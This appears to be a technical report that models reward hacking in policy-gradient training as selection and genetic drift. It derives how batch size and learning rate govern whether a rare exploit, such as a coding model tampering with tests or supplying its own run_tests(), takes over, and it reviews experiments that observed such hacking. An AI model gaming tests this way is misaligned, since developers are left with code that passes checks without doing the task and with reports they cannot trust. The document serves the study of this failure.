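# Batch size and learning rate as genetic drift and selection in policy-gradient training

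## Policy gradients, reward hacking and genetic drift: the background

Policy-gradient training is a family of reinforcement-learning methods in which a model generates behaviours at random, receives a numerical score for each, and then changes so that the better-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of language models use it widely, for example to train coding models on problems that a program can grade. Each change is based on a limited number of attempts, so it depends partly on chance. A behaviour that happens to appear often or score well in one batch can become more likely, even if another batch would have made it less likely.

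Population geneticists call the effect of this kind of luck genetic drift. In a finite population, the share of individuals carrying a gene variant shifts from one generation to the next partly because some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, showed that for a learner with two possible actions, the resemblance between learning and genetic drift extends to the equations.

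### Policies, rollouts and updates

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each thing a model might do. For a language model, it is a distribution over responses to a prompt, and a rollout is one complete response drawn from that distribution. In a drastically simplified example, a coding model given a programming problem has two options. It can write an honest solution, which may or may not pass the tests, or it can tamper with the tests so that they pass regardless of the code. The probability of tampering is x.

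Training does not set x directly. It changes the model's parameters, and the probabilities follow from these through a function with the name softmax. The softmax takes one real number for each option, exponentiates them all and divides each by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With two options only the difference θ between the two numbers matters, and

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

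At θ = 0 the model tampers half the time, at θ = −2.2 about 10 percent of the time, and at θ = −4.6 about 1 percent. No finite θ makes x exactly zero or one.

The simplest policy-gradient rule is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. In one update the trainer draws B rollouts from the current policy, obtains a reward Rᵢ for each, and moves the parameters:

θ ← θ + α · (1/B) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) · ∇log π(aᵢ)

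Here π(aᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to the i-th rollout, and ∇log π(aᵢ) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. B is the batch size, and α is the learning rate, which multiplies the whole estimate. The baseline b is a reference score, often the average reward, that does not depend on which option the rollout took. The difference Rᵢ − b is the rollout's advantage. The update makes the rollout's behaviour more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

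Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update. In the two-option case, ∇log π equals 1 − x for tampering and −x for honest code. Weighting these by their probabilities gives x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0, so any constant times that average is also zero. A good baseline reduces the scatter of individual updates around the expected one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, takes its baseline from the mean reward of several rollouts of the same prompt. The number of rollouts per prompt is the group size G, and the batch size is the number of prompts times G.

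An example shows how large the scatter can be. Let x be 10 percent, let tampering always earn a reward of 1, and let an honest attempt earn 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward, 0.55, serves as the baseline. On average, one update moves θ by 0.045α in favour of tampering, because tampering earns more reward. But in a batch of only ten rollouts, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none involves tampering. If seven of the ten honest attempts in such a batch pass, θ *falls* by 0.015α, which favours honest attempts even though they earn less on average. If another batch contains two cases of tampering and eight honest attempts, four of which pass, θ rises by 0.085α, nearly twice the average. With α = 1, the first batch takes x from 10 to 9.9 percent and the second takes it from 10 to 10.8 percent.

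Over all possible batches of ten, the step in θ has a standard deviation of 0.041α, almost as large as its mean. With batches of a hundred, the standard deviation falls to 0.013α and the mean stays the same. Changing the learning rate scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

### Reward hacking and its onset

Tampering with tests is a case of reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines reward hacking as a trained policy earning high reward without completing the intended task. The reward captures only part of what the developer wants, and the update rule above uses only the reward, so training reinforces a trick exactly as it would a real solution. Gui lists known tricks in coding, including deleting or modifying tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a status that signals success. In this report, "exploit" means any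 one such behaviour, and "reward hacking" means a policy's use of exploits.

One experimental set-up comes close to the two-option example. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, gave a model programming exercises from the website LeetCode, with a prompt that mentioned an evaluation function called run_tests() but never displayed it. The model could therefore write a run_tests() of its own, and the grader would run it. A rollout earned 0.5 for code that compiles and a further 3 for passing either the genuine tests or the model's own, so a successful exploit paid as much as a correct solution. The researchers counted a rollout as a hack even when its code was correct, if the accompanying run_tests() was weaker than the genuine tests. Their default update used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, a batch of 256, and a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. (That figure is not comparable with the α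 = 1 of the toy example, because in a real network one step moves millions of weights at once.)

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. Other definitions give different onsets. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a language-model judge in which they had planted a known bias. They defined onset as the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that show the planted shortcut. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. For a judge that favoured a particular output format, that result was step 301, but the latest of the twelve was step 443, in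 the same run. A difference of a hundred steps between two runs therefore means little unless both use the same definition. From here on, onset means the first update at which a stated share of rollouts, usually half, are exploits.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, treats reward hacking as a rise in acceptance by the tests together with a fall in correctness. These trends are suited to judging whether a run went wrong but not when, and the paper does not try to date it.

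The reward function alone does not determine when reward hacking emerges, which is why the AI company Prime Intellect calls it a "dynamics problem." In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the trainers secretly rewarded a model for using an arbitrary word. Even a word that appeared in only 0.16 percent of the model's initial responses had reached 47.7 percent by step 100. The exploit must have some probability at the start, because an update can reinforce only behavior that appears in the sampled responses.

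### Chance in a finite population

The standard model of genetic drift is the Wright-Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In its simplest version, the haploid one, each individual carries one copy of the gene. A population has N individuals, and a fraction x of them are of type A. To form the next generation, each of N offspring inherits the type of a parent drawn at random, with replacement, from the current generation. The whole parental generation then dies.

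If the types are equally fit, the expected share of A among the offspring is still x. The actual share varies around it, because the number of A offspring follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of the new frequency is

x(1 − x) / N.

At x = 0.5, the change in frequency per generation thus has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in a population of ten and 1.6 in a population of a thousand. (Textbooks often print 2N instead of N; Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, explains that this version describes diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene.) These random steps accumulate until type A has either taken over the population (fixation) or vanished from it (loss). Without mutation, both are permanent. If the types are equally fit, the probability that A reaches fixation equals its current frequency.

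Selection biases the choice of parent. An A individual is 1 + s times as likely as a non-A individual to become a parent, where s is the selection coefficient. Kim instead measures the coefficient as how far a type's fitness falls below that of the fittest type, which gives nearly the same number when s is small.

Now take ten individuals, one of them of type A, with s = 0.1. That is a strong advantage by biological standards. The chance that a given offspring has the A parent is 1.1/10.1, or 10.9 percent, and the chance that none of the ten does is 32 percent. Without any advantage it would have been 35 percent. So in nearly a third of such populations the better type is gone after one generation, for no reason except the draw. For its eventual fate there is an approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which puts the probability of fixation at

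(1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Here that is about one in five. The favoured type dies out in the other four cases.

A larger population helps a favoured type survive its early days if it starts with more copies of that type. A population of a thousand in which a hundred individuals are of type A has the same starting frequency and the same s, but it almost never loses the type. If only one of the thousand is of type A, the population still loses the type about four times in five.

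Real populations break the model's assumptions, for example when some individuals leave hundreds of offspring and most leave none, or when numbers crash every few years. Geneticists account for this with the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealized Wright–Fisher population that would show the same amount of genetic drift as the real one. A herd of a thousand in which a handful of males father every calf may have an Nₑ of a few dozen. Kim gives estimates of at least 10⁸ for bacteria and between 10⁴ and 10⁵ for vertebrates, and notes that Nₑ is usually far below the number of breeding individuals. Kim also compares the strength of selection, s, with the strength of genetic drift, 1/Nₑ, which gives the ratio Nₑs, exactly one in the ten-individual example. Chance determines which type prevails when this ratio is far below one, and selection does when it is far above one, provided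 the type survives its first few generations.

In training, a behaviour corresponds to a type, its probability under the policy to the type's frequency, and its reward to fitness. The offspring in a Wright–Fisher population make up the whole next generation, whereas a batch of rollouts only nudges the existing policy, by an amount that depends on α, so there is no reason to assume that a batch of 256 rollouts behaves like a population of 256. An exploit also never disappears completely, because a softmax probability never reaches zero, but it is lost in practice when it has become too rare for any batch to contain it.

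### Two meanings of "drift"

The word "drift" is a trap for anyone who reads both literatures. Stochastic calculus, the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, writes the change in x over a short time as an average part plus a random part:

dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dW,

where dW stands for the random shocks. Mathematicians call the average part, μ, the drift. Geneticists use the word for the random part. A sentence such as "drift dominates at small x" thus has opposite meanings in the two fields.

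A single article can use "drift" in both senses. Fabbricatore and Palyulin call the average term of their equation the drift, but label the variance term "random genetic drift" when they draw the parallel with biology. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a study of runs that break down during training, uses only the mathematicians' sense and contrasts drift with noise. Here "genetic drift" always means the random change in a frequency that comes from finite sampling, and the average term is called the "mean change". Selection is the part of the mean change that comes from a difference in reward.

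### Runs that differ only in their seed

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, especially which rollouts the policy produces. Two runs with the same model, prompts, reward, learning rate and batch size but different seeds differ only by chance, yet they can end very differently. Of ten such runs in *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven were hacking by step 120, two had collapsed into solving nothing, and one had done neither.

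But chance does not always affect the outcome noticeably. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* found hacking in all five seeds, but exploits already made up 56 percent of the responses that passed the tests, and about 39 percent of all responses, before reinforcement learning began, which left little room for chance to matter. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, at each learning rate that led to a breakdown, three seeds broke down in the same batch. The paper attributes this to a mean change much larger than the noise.

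If one run starts reward hacking early and another, identical except for its seed, does so much later or never, how much of the difference can sampling noise explain?

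## How one update splits into selection and genetic drift

An update consists of an average change, which all seeds share, and a random deviation from it. Fabbricatore and Palyulin calculated both for a learner that has two options and samples one rollout per update. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant of the rule in the background section.

This variant, the natural policy gradient, corrects for the softmax's uneven response to θ. Raising θ by 0.1 moves x from 50 to 52.5 percent, but moves a rare behaviour only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, because x changes with θ at the rate x(1 − x). The natural policy gradient divides each step in θ by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameter. With two options, the Fisher information is also x(1 − x), so the two factors cancel. Language-model training normally uses the ordinary softmax gradient,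 but the natural policy gradient has simpler equations and matches population genetics more closely.

Let the exploit have probability x, an average reward r₁ and a reward variance σ₁², and let the honest solution have r₂ and σ₂². One rollout with reward R then moves θ by

+α(R − b)/x if it is an exploit,
−α(R − b)/(1 − x) if it is honest.

Multiplying by x(1 − x) gives the change in x, to a first approximation:

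+α(R − b)(1 − x) if it is an exploit,
−α(R − b)x if it is honest.

### The mean and the variance of the change

The policy samples the exploit with probability x and the honest solution with probability 1 − x, so the mean change is

x · α(r₁ − b)(1 − x) − (1 − x) · α(r₂ − b)x = αx(1 − x)Δ,

where Δ = r₁ − r₂ is the reward gap. The baseline b has dropped out. This is the selection term. It is positive whenever the exploit pays more on average, and it is small when either option is rare.

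The variance is the average of the squared change minus the square of the mean change. After some algebra it comes to

α²x(1 − x)v, with v = (1 − x)σ₁² + xσ₂² + [(1 − x)(r₁ − b) + x(r₂ − b)]².

Fabbricatore and Palyulin write d₁ for v, and their published equation contains a diffusion coefficient D, which is half the variance. The exploit's reward variance has the weight 1 − x, rather than x, because an honest rollout barely moves x when exploits are rare, whereas a single exploit moves it a lot. For a rare exploit, v is therefore close to σ₁² + (r₁ − b)², and chance variation among the few sampled exploits accounts for nearly all the noise.

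In the earlier coding example, where the policy tampers 10 percent of the time, Δ = 0.5 and v = 0.185. The mean change in x is 0.045α, the same as the ordinary gradient gave for θ.

Kimura described a gene's frequency with an equation of the same form. Without mutation, its mean change per generation is x(1 − x)s and its variance is x(1 − x)/N. The variance term is genetic drift, which *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) says "ought to be called genetic diffusion". Both terms contain the factor x(1 − x), for genes and for the policy. Fabbricatore and Palyulin point out that population geneticists put selection and genetic drift into the model as separate assumptions, while here both follow from a single update rule.

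### A term that resembles mutation

The first approximation ignores the curvature of the softmax. Suppose x is 1 percent and noise moves θ up or down by 1 with equal chance. Then x becomes either 2.7 percent or 0.4 percent, so its expected value rises to 1.5 percent even though the expected value of θ has not changed. Noise in θ therefore raises the expected value of x when x is below 50 percent and lowers it when x is above 50 percent.

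Fabbricatore and Palyulin include this effect by carrying the expansion to second order in α. The mean change gains the term

(α²/2)(1 − 2x)m, with m = (1 − x)[σ₁² + (r₁ − b)²] + x[σ₂² + (r₂ − b)²].

Fabbricatore and Palyulin label this term "mutations" because it has the same shape as a term in Kimura's equation. If each of two gene types turns into the other at a rate μ, that equation contains the term μ(1 − 2x), which keeps either type from disappearing. But rollouts don't turn into other kinds of rollout, and a trainer cannot set this "mutation rate" separately from the noise, since both come from the same random steps. The second-order expansion also adds a small term to the variance, proportional to α⁴, which matters only near x = 0 and x = 1. Fabbricatore and Palyulin regard this term as the main difference from Kimura's equation.

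The paper compares the equation with simulated learners at α = 0.01. In one test, 100 learners chose between two options with normally distributed rewards, with means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner started with a 97.5 percent probability of choosing the worse option. The published plot shows these runs and their average beside the equation's predicted trajectory. A second test raised the standard deviation to 9 to make the mutation-like term more visible. In a third, both options had a mean reward of zero, and the variance of x grew linearly with time, as expected under genetic drift alone. The paper presents the results as plots without a measure of error. No option started with a probability below 2.5 percent, so the tests do not cover a behaviour that the policy produces once in a thousand rollouts.

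### From batch size to population size

Fabbricatore and Palyulin's learner updates after every rollout. If it instead averages B independent rollouts, the mean change stays the same and the variance falls to α²x(1 − x)v/B. Setting the two terms equal to Kimura's gives

s = αΔ,
N = B/(α²v),
Ns = BΔ/(αv).

A batch of 256 rollouts behaves like a population of 256 only if α²v = 1. With v = 1 and α = 0.1, it behaves like a population of 25,600.

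A special case shows where the α² comes from. If every rollout has an advantage of 1, whichever option it took, the first-order rule moves x a fraction α of the way towards the share of exploits in the batch. At α = 1, the new x equals that share, and the learner is a Wright–Fisher population of B individuals. At α = 0.1, the new x is nine tenths of the old x plus one tenth of the batch's share. This reduces the sampling error to a tenth and its variance to a hundredth, so the effective population is a hundred times the batch size.

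Selection also weakens when the learning rate falls, but only in proportion to α. Halving α therefore quadruples N, halves s and doubles Ns. Doubling the batch also doubles Ns, because it doubles N without changing s. Doubling every reward and the baseline halves Ns, just as doubling the learning rate does, because it doubles Δ and quadruples v.

The ratio of learning rate to batch size governs more than this one product. If one unit of time is 1/α updates, then for small α

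mean change per unit of time = x(1 − x)Δ + (α/B)(1 − 2x)m/2,
variance per unit of time = (α/B)x(1 − x)v.

α and B appear only as the ratio α/B, so two runs with the same ratio should follow the same statistical course, though one takes fewer updates. Fabbricatore and Palyulin also show that a learning rate falling as 1/√t minimises their upper bound on the reward lost during learning. Under that schedule Ns grows as √t, so chance has the most influence early in a run.

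*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same population size for GRPO. It treats the error from sampling only G rollouts per prompt as genetic drift and finds a noise variance proportional to α²/G, so the effective population is proportional to G/α². However, its equation combines the noise term of the natural gradient with the mean change of the ordinary softmax gradient, which contains an extra factor of x(1 − x).

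### The chance that a rare exploit takes over

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability that a type eventually takes over from just two quantities, the mean M and the variance V of the change in its frequency. With

G(x) = exp(−∫ 2M/V dx),

the probability of fixation from a starting frequency x₀ is the integral of G from 0 to x₀ divided by its integral from 0 to 1. For the policy, without the mutation-like term, the factors x(1 − x) cancel and

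M/V = BΔ/(αv).

This is the selection-to-noise ratio, and it equals Ns. If v stays constant, so does the ratio, and the integrals give

P(fixation) = (1 − e^(−2BΔx₀/(αv))) / (1 − e^(−2BΔ/(αv))).

This is the fixation formula from the background section with Ns written out. (Kimura's worked example is diploid and so has 4Ns in place of 2Ns, but the general formula covers haploids too.)

Take an exploit with a starting probability of 0.001, and let Δ = v = 1.

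| Learning rate α | Batch size B | N | s | Ns | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 6,400 | 0.1 | 640 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 80,000 | 0.01 | 800 | 80% |

All three values of Ns are far above one, but drift can still eliminate the exploit because it starts out so rare. At 0.1 percent of a population of 800, the exploit has the equivalent of less than one carrier. The larger batch raises that to about six. The smaller learning rate raises it to 80, and although each carrier has only a tenth of the advantage, the exploit is least likely to disappear in this case.

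According to the formula, noise suppresses a rare exploit, so larger batches and smaller learning rates, the usual ways to make training more stable, make the exploit more likely to take over. A smaller learning rate also delays the takeover. On average the natural gradient raises θ by αΔ per update, and θ must rise by 6.9 for the exploit to go from 0.1 to 50 percent. That takes about 69 updates at α = 0.1 and 690 at α = 0.01, so a run at the smaller rate that stops after 200 updates could miss an exploit that would have taken over later.

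### Where the formula fails

Kimura assumed a large population whose composition changes little from one generation to the next. The assumption of small changes fails in all three cases in the table. Under the first-order rule, one sampled exploit with an advantage of 1 raises x by about α/B. With α = 0.1 and B = 8, the increase is 1.25 percentage points, or 12.5 times the starting probability. In the other two cases, the increase is 1.6 and 1.25 times the starting probability.

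The exact step is even larger. A single lucky rollout moves θ by α/(Bx), which is 12.5 in the middle case, and the softmax turns this into a jump in probability from 0.1 percent to 99.6 percent.

A variance also contains no information about direction. Suppose that the exploit always earns 1, honest code always earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward. For a rare exploit, this gives Δ = 1 and v ≈ 1, as in the table. Exploits in the batch always have a positive advantage and honest rollouts always have a slightly negative one, and both raise x. The exploit therefore cannot lose probability, but the formula still gives it an 85 percent chance of loss in the middle case, because it treats rare upward jumps as noise that could equally have gone downward.

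An exploit that sometimes fails is in real danger of being lost. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 on 80 percent of attempts and 0 otherwise, while honest code earns 1 on 40 percent. At α = 0.1 and B = 8, Kimura's formula gives the exploit an 18 percent chance of taking over. In the exact process, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first sampled exploit succeeds. Success raises x to about 64 percent, while failure cuts it to below one in 100,000, and the policy may not sample another exploit for thousands of updates. The real chance of an early takeover is therefore about 80 percent. With 64 rollouts per batch, a first failure would only cut x from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, leaving the exploit a good chance of recovering. A larger batch still helps the exploit, but the percentages are quite different from the formula's.

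The formula also omits the mutation-like term, which makes a rare exploit more likely and is larger than selection when x is below αm/(2BΔ). For m = Δ = 1, that threshold is 0.6 percent in the middle case, six times the starting probability, and just below the starting probability in the other two cases.

The small-step approximation holds only when x is well above α/B. When Δ and v are both near 1, an exploit that common is almost certain to take over, so the formula is least reliable when the outcome is uncertain. The dependence on α/B is more reliable than the percentages, because the size of the exact jump also depends on α and B only through α/B.

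### The same ratio in supervised learning

Researchers had already found this ratio in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the error from a small random batch of examples and takes a step downhill. The average step is proportional to α and its variance to α²/B, so dividing the average by the variance gives B/α here too. This scaling comes from averaging a sample and multiplying by a step size, so it isn't specific to evolution.

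Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied how SGD behaves near a minimum. With a constant learning rate α, it keeps moving around the minimum instead of settling there. In one dimension, if the error curve has curvature k, the gradient of a single example has variance c, and the batch size is B, they found that the parameter has variance αc/(2Bk).

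In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) defined a "noise scale" of roughly αN/B, where N is the number of training examples, not a population size. They predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that the batch size with the best test accuracy grows in proportion to the learning rate.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, showed that α and B enter the continuous-time equation for SGD only as α/B. They tested this on image classifiers. A network trained with α = 0.001 and batches of 128 had nearly the same learning curve as one trained with α = 0.005 and batches of 640. When they moved from small batches to large ones, multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size reproduced the original curve better than multiplying it by the square root of that factor. (For adaptive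 optimizers such as Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule instead.)

Jastrzębski and colleagues also argued that a higher α/B leads SGD to wider minima, but this claim is less secure. Luo and Wang (2020) repeated the comparison numerically in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* and concluded that the relationship may not hold outside the special case considered in the original work. The curvature of the error surface and the covariance of the gradient noise matter separately. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, likewise limits the idea of α/B as an "effective temperature" to special cases, such as noise that is equally strong in every direction.

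The continuous-time equation and the policy equation both keep the noise while treating the steps as infinitely small. However, *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that, at a fixed batch size, the noise vanishes as the learning rate α goes to zero. Both equations are therefore approximations for small but finite α, and they can miss effects of the step size itself. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) develops equations for SGD that retain both the noise and these effects.

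### What changes when the policy produces its own data

In supervised learning, an example that makes up 0.1 percent of the data set keeps appearing in 0.1 percent of draws, however badly the model handles it. In policy-gradient training, the policy generates its own data, so an exploit appears less often as its probability x falls. With a batch size of B = 8, an exploit at x = 0.001 appears about once in 125 updates. If chance reduces x to 0.00001, the interval grows to about 12,500 updates, and training has few opportunities to reward the exploit and reinforce it.

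*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small experiment with three answers, all correct. GRPO concentrated probability on one of them. The other two became so rare that the expected number of samples per update was far below one. After that they received almost no gradient and could not recover. The collapse was faster and more predictable when the starting probabilities were more uneven.

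Mandt and colleagues also assume that the variance of the noise is roughly constant near a minimum, which is why SGD keeps moving there. A policy's noise instead shrinks as one option approaches certainty, because the batches contain less and less variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when several options are equally good, REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single option with probability one if the learning rate is small enough and there is no penalty for departing from the original model.

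This need not be the wrong option when rewards differ. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a proof that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the best action at any learning rate. However, the proof assumes unlimited training, so it doesn't guarantee that a finite run will reach the best action.

### From mini-batches back to evolution

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, use the analogy in the opposite direction. In their model, each member of a population encounters a randomly chosen environment in every generation, much as each step of SGD uses a random part of the data. An organism's success then depends partly on which environment it happened to meet. If a typical genotype has mean fitness f and a variance V across environments, and if selection is strong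 and mutation weak, the effective population size is approximately

Nₑ ≈ N/(1 + V/f²).

When the standard deviation of fitness equals its mean, the population behaves as if it were half its actual size. Reward variance also reduces the policy's population size, B/(α²v), because a larger σ₁² raises v. In Ferretti and colleagues' simulations of 128 individuals, the varied environments shifted the population towards genotypes whose fitness was steadier but slightly lower on average. Their formula has no counterpart to the α² in the policy's population size, because each generation in their model completely replaces the previous one.

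Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, goes further and derives SGD and several more elaborate optimizers from a model of an evolving asexual population. The model divides a large population, which evolves predictably, into small lineages that undergo genetic drift. The genetic variance within a lineage acts as its learning rate. For the lineages to add up correctly to the whole population, their random steps must have the covariance

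W = μ²I − (V′ − V),

to leading order, where μ here is the size of mutations, I is the identity matrix, and V and V′ are the lineage's variance before and after a generation. An optimizer with noise of this kind is a faithful simulation of evolution, although Adam needs a change to its momentum term first.

The noise that Grimmer's result requires depends on mutation and on changes in variance, not on batch size, and the optimizer has to add it. The result therefore does not imply that the noise in ordinary training is genetic drift in this sense. Each individual in Grimmer's model is also a complete setting of a network's parameters, so a population consists of many models, whereas in Fabbricatore and Palyulin's model the population is a single policy and the competing types are the things it might do.

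## Why noise delays an exploit under the ordinary softmax gradient

The fixation formula above applies to the natural policy gradient. Language models are usually trained with the ordinary softmax gradient, under which one lucky rollout raises a rare exploit's probability much less. In the earlier natural-gradient example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of eight, one such rollout raised the probability from 0.1 to 99.6 percent. Under the ordinary gradient, the same rollout moves θ by only 0.0125 and raises the probability to 0.101 percent.

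The difference comes from the natural gradient's division by x(1 − x), which makes its steps largest when one option is rare. Without that division, a rare exploit's probability changes little in either direction, so one unlucky batch can't eliminate it. A run of unlucky batches can still lower the probability, and the lower it gets, the more slowly it recovers.

### A random walk with an upward push

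With two options, θ is the natural logarithm of the exploit's odds, x/(1 − x). Under the ordinary gradient, one update changes θ with

mean αx(1 − x)Δ and variance α²x(1 − x)v/B,

where Δ is the reward gap and v the noise term from the previous section. Under the natural gradient, the mean is αΔ and the variance is α²v/(Bx(1 − x)). There the push on θ is the same at every x, while the noise grows without limit as the exploit gets rarer. Under the ordinary gradient both shrink together, and their ratio, BΔ/(αv), is the same at every x as long as v is constant. For a rare exploit v is nearly constant, because it depends almost entirely on the exploit's own rewards.

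Because the ratio is constant, we can measure time by the variance θ has accumulated instead of by the number of updates. θ accumulates about ten times as much variance per update when the exploit is at 1 percent as when it is at 0.1 percent, so this clock runs faster when the exploit is more common. On this clock, θ gains a variance of one and rises on average by BΔ/(αv) per unit of time, whatever x is. If the individual steps are small, θ follows Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, with a steady upward push.

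Let

γ = 2BΔ/(αv).

The probability that the exploit's odds ever fall to 1/F of their starting value is then F^(−γ).

The derivation treats e^(−γθ) as the stake in a fair game. The upward push lowers this quantity on average, the noise raises it because the exponential is curved, and with this choice of γ the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the game stops if the odds have fallen by a factor of F. At that point the quantity is F^γ times its starting value. In all other runs θ eventually rises without limit, and the quantity goes to zero. Since the average must equal the starting value, the probability of the fall times F^γ is one. (Tor Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* contains the same argument for Brownian motion with a push of any size.)

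At γ = 1, the odds fall tenfold at some point in 10 percent of runs, and a thousandfold in 0.1 percent. At γ = 2, those chances are one in a hundred and one in a million. These chances don't depend on the starting probability, whereas Kimura's result for the natural gradient depends heavily on it. With α = 0.1, B = 8 and Δ = v = 1, γ is 160, and the chance that the odds ever drop by 5 percent is about 1 in 3,700. At the same settings, an exploit that started at 0.1 percent had an 85 percent chance of being lost under Kimura's formula.

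### From a fall in probability to a delay

While the exploit is rare, θ rises by about αΔx per update on average. Without noise, an exploit that starts at x₀ takes about 1/(αΔx₀) updates to become common. For x₀ = 0.001, α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, that is about 10,000 updates, compared with 69 under the natural gradient. If noise first cuts the odds by a factor of F, the exploit then takes F times as long to become common. The probability of a delay by a factor of more than F is therefore roughly F^(−γ). This is a power-law tail with index γ, which is much heavier than the tail of a bell curve.

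The full distribution follows from a result about Brownian motion that the actuary Daniel Dufresne published in 1990. For a rare exploit, the waiting time is

(1/(αΔx₀)) · γ/G,

where G is a random number from the gamma distribution with shape γ. The average waiting time is γ/(γ − 1) times the noise-free time if γ is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| γ | Median wait, relative to no noise | Average wait, relative to no noise | Chance of waiting over ten times as long |
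|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.44 | infinite | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | infinite | 25% |

In the model, every run eventually reaches the exploit, even though the average time to reach it is infinite. A few runs take so long that the average never converges as more runs are included. The typical delay is much smaller. At γ = 1, half of all runs take less than one and a half times as long as they would without noise.

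These numbers come from a two-option model with small steps and constant noise, not from measurements of a language model. They also overstate the risk to an exploit whose reward is always above the baseline when honest code's reward is always below it, because chance can't lower that exploit's probability under either gradient.

How often is γ as low as 1? It helps to replace the learning rate, which means little outside the toy model, by the noise-free waiting time T = 1/(αΔx₀). This gives

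γ = 2n · Δ²/v, with n = BTx₀.

Here n is the number of exploits that the starting policy would produce in T updates. With a batch of 256, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.1 percent, and a learning rate at which it would take over after 200 updates without noise, n is about 51. If the reward gap equals the noise's standard deviation (Δ² = v), γ is about 100 and noise makes almost no difference. If the gap is only a tenth of the standard deviation, γ is about 1. So noise causes long delays if the exploit's reward is only slightly higher than the alternative's, or if the learning rate is so high that a few sampled exploits decide the outcome.

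### The threshold for two options

Theorists have studied the same process as a multi-armed bandit problem. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which gives random rewards with a fixed average, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best option, which is the one with the highest average reward. If a developer's reward function gives an exploit the highest average reward, the exploit is the best option, so a theorem that guarantees the learner will succeed also guarantees that it will reward hack.

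The papers define the learning rate differently. They give each option its own logit (the number that goes into the softmax), and each update moves the two logits in opposite directions, so the difference between them moves twice as far as θ does in the single-parameter rule. With α as the rate per logit, γ is therefore BΔ/(αv) instead of 2BΔ/(αv). For one rollout per update and v = 1, γ is Δ/α, so it equals its critical value of 1 when the learning rate equals the reward gap. The rest of this section uses the rate per logit.

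*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* proves that for two options the expected regret grows only logarithmically with time if α is below Δ. The bound includes a constant with γ − 1 in its denominator, and this constant grows without limit as α approaches Δ. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) extends the result to unequal reward variances and arbitrary starting probabilities. For two options, it requires α to be below Δ divided by the larger variance. Its bound also has a constant term. When the best option is rare, that term equals the average wait from the model above multiplied by Δ, the reward lost per update while waiting.

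Both results concern the continuous-time equation. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) analyzed the step-by-step algorithm with rewards between −1 and 1. They proved logarithmic regret for learning rates just below Δ. For learning rates just above Δ, they constructed a case in which regret grows as a power of time. In that case, one option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with an average of Δ, and the other always gives 0.

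In this case only the better option can change the policy, since a reward of 0 produces no update. While that option is rare, each time the policy samples it the log-odds go up or down by about 2α. This is the old problem of the gambler's ruin, and its solution is that the odds ever fall by a factor of F with probability of about

F^(−λ/α), where λ = ½ ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)).

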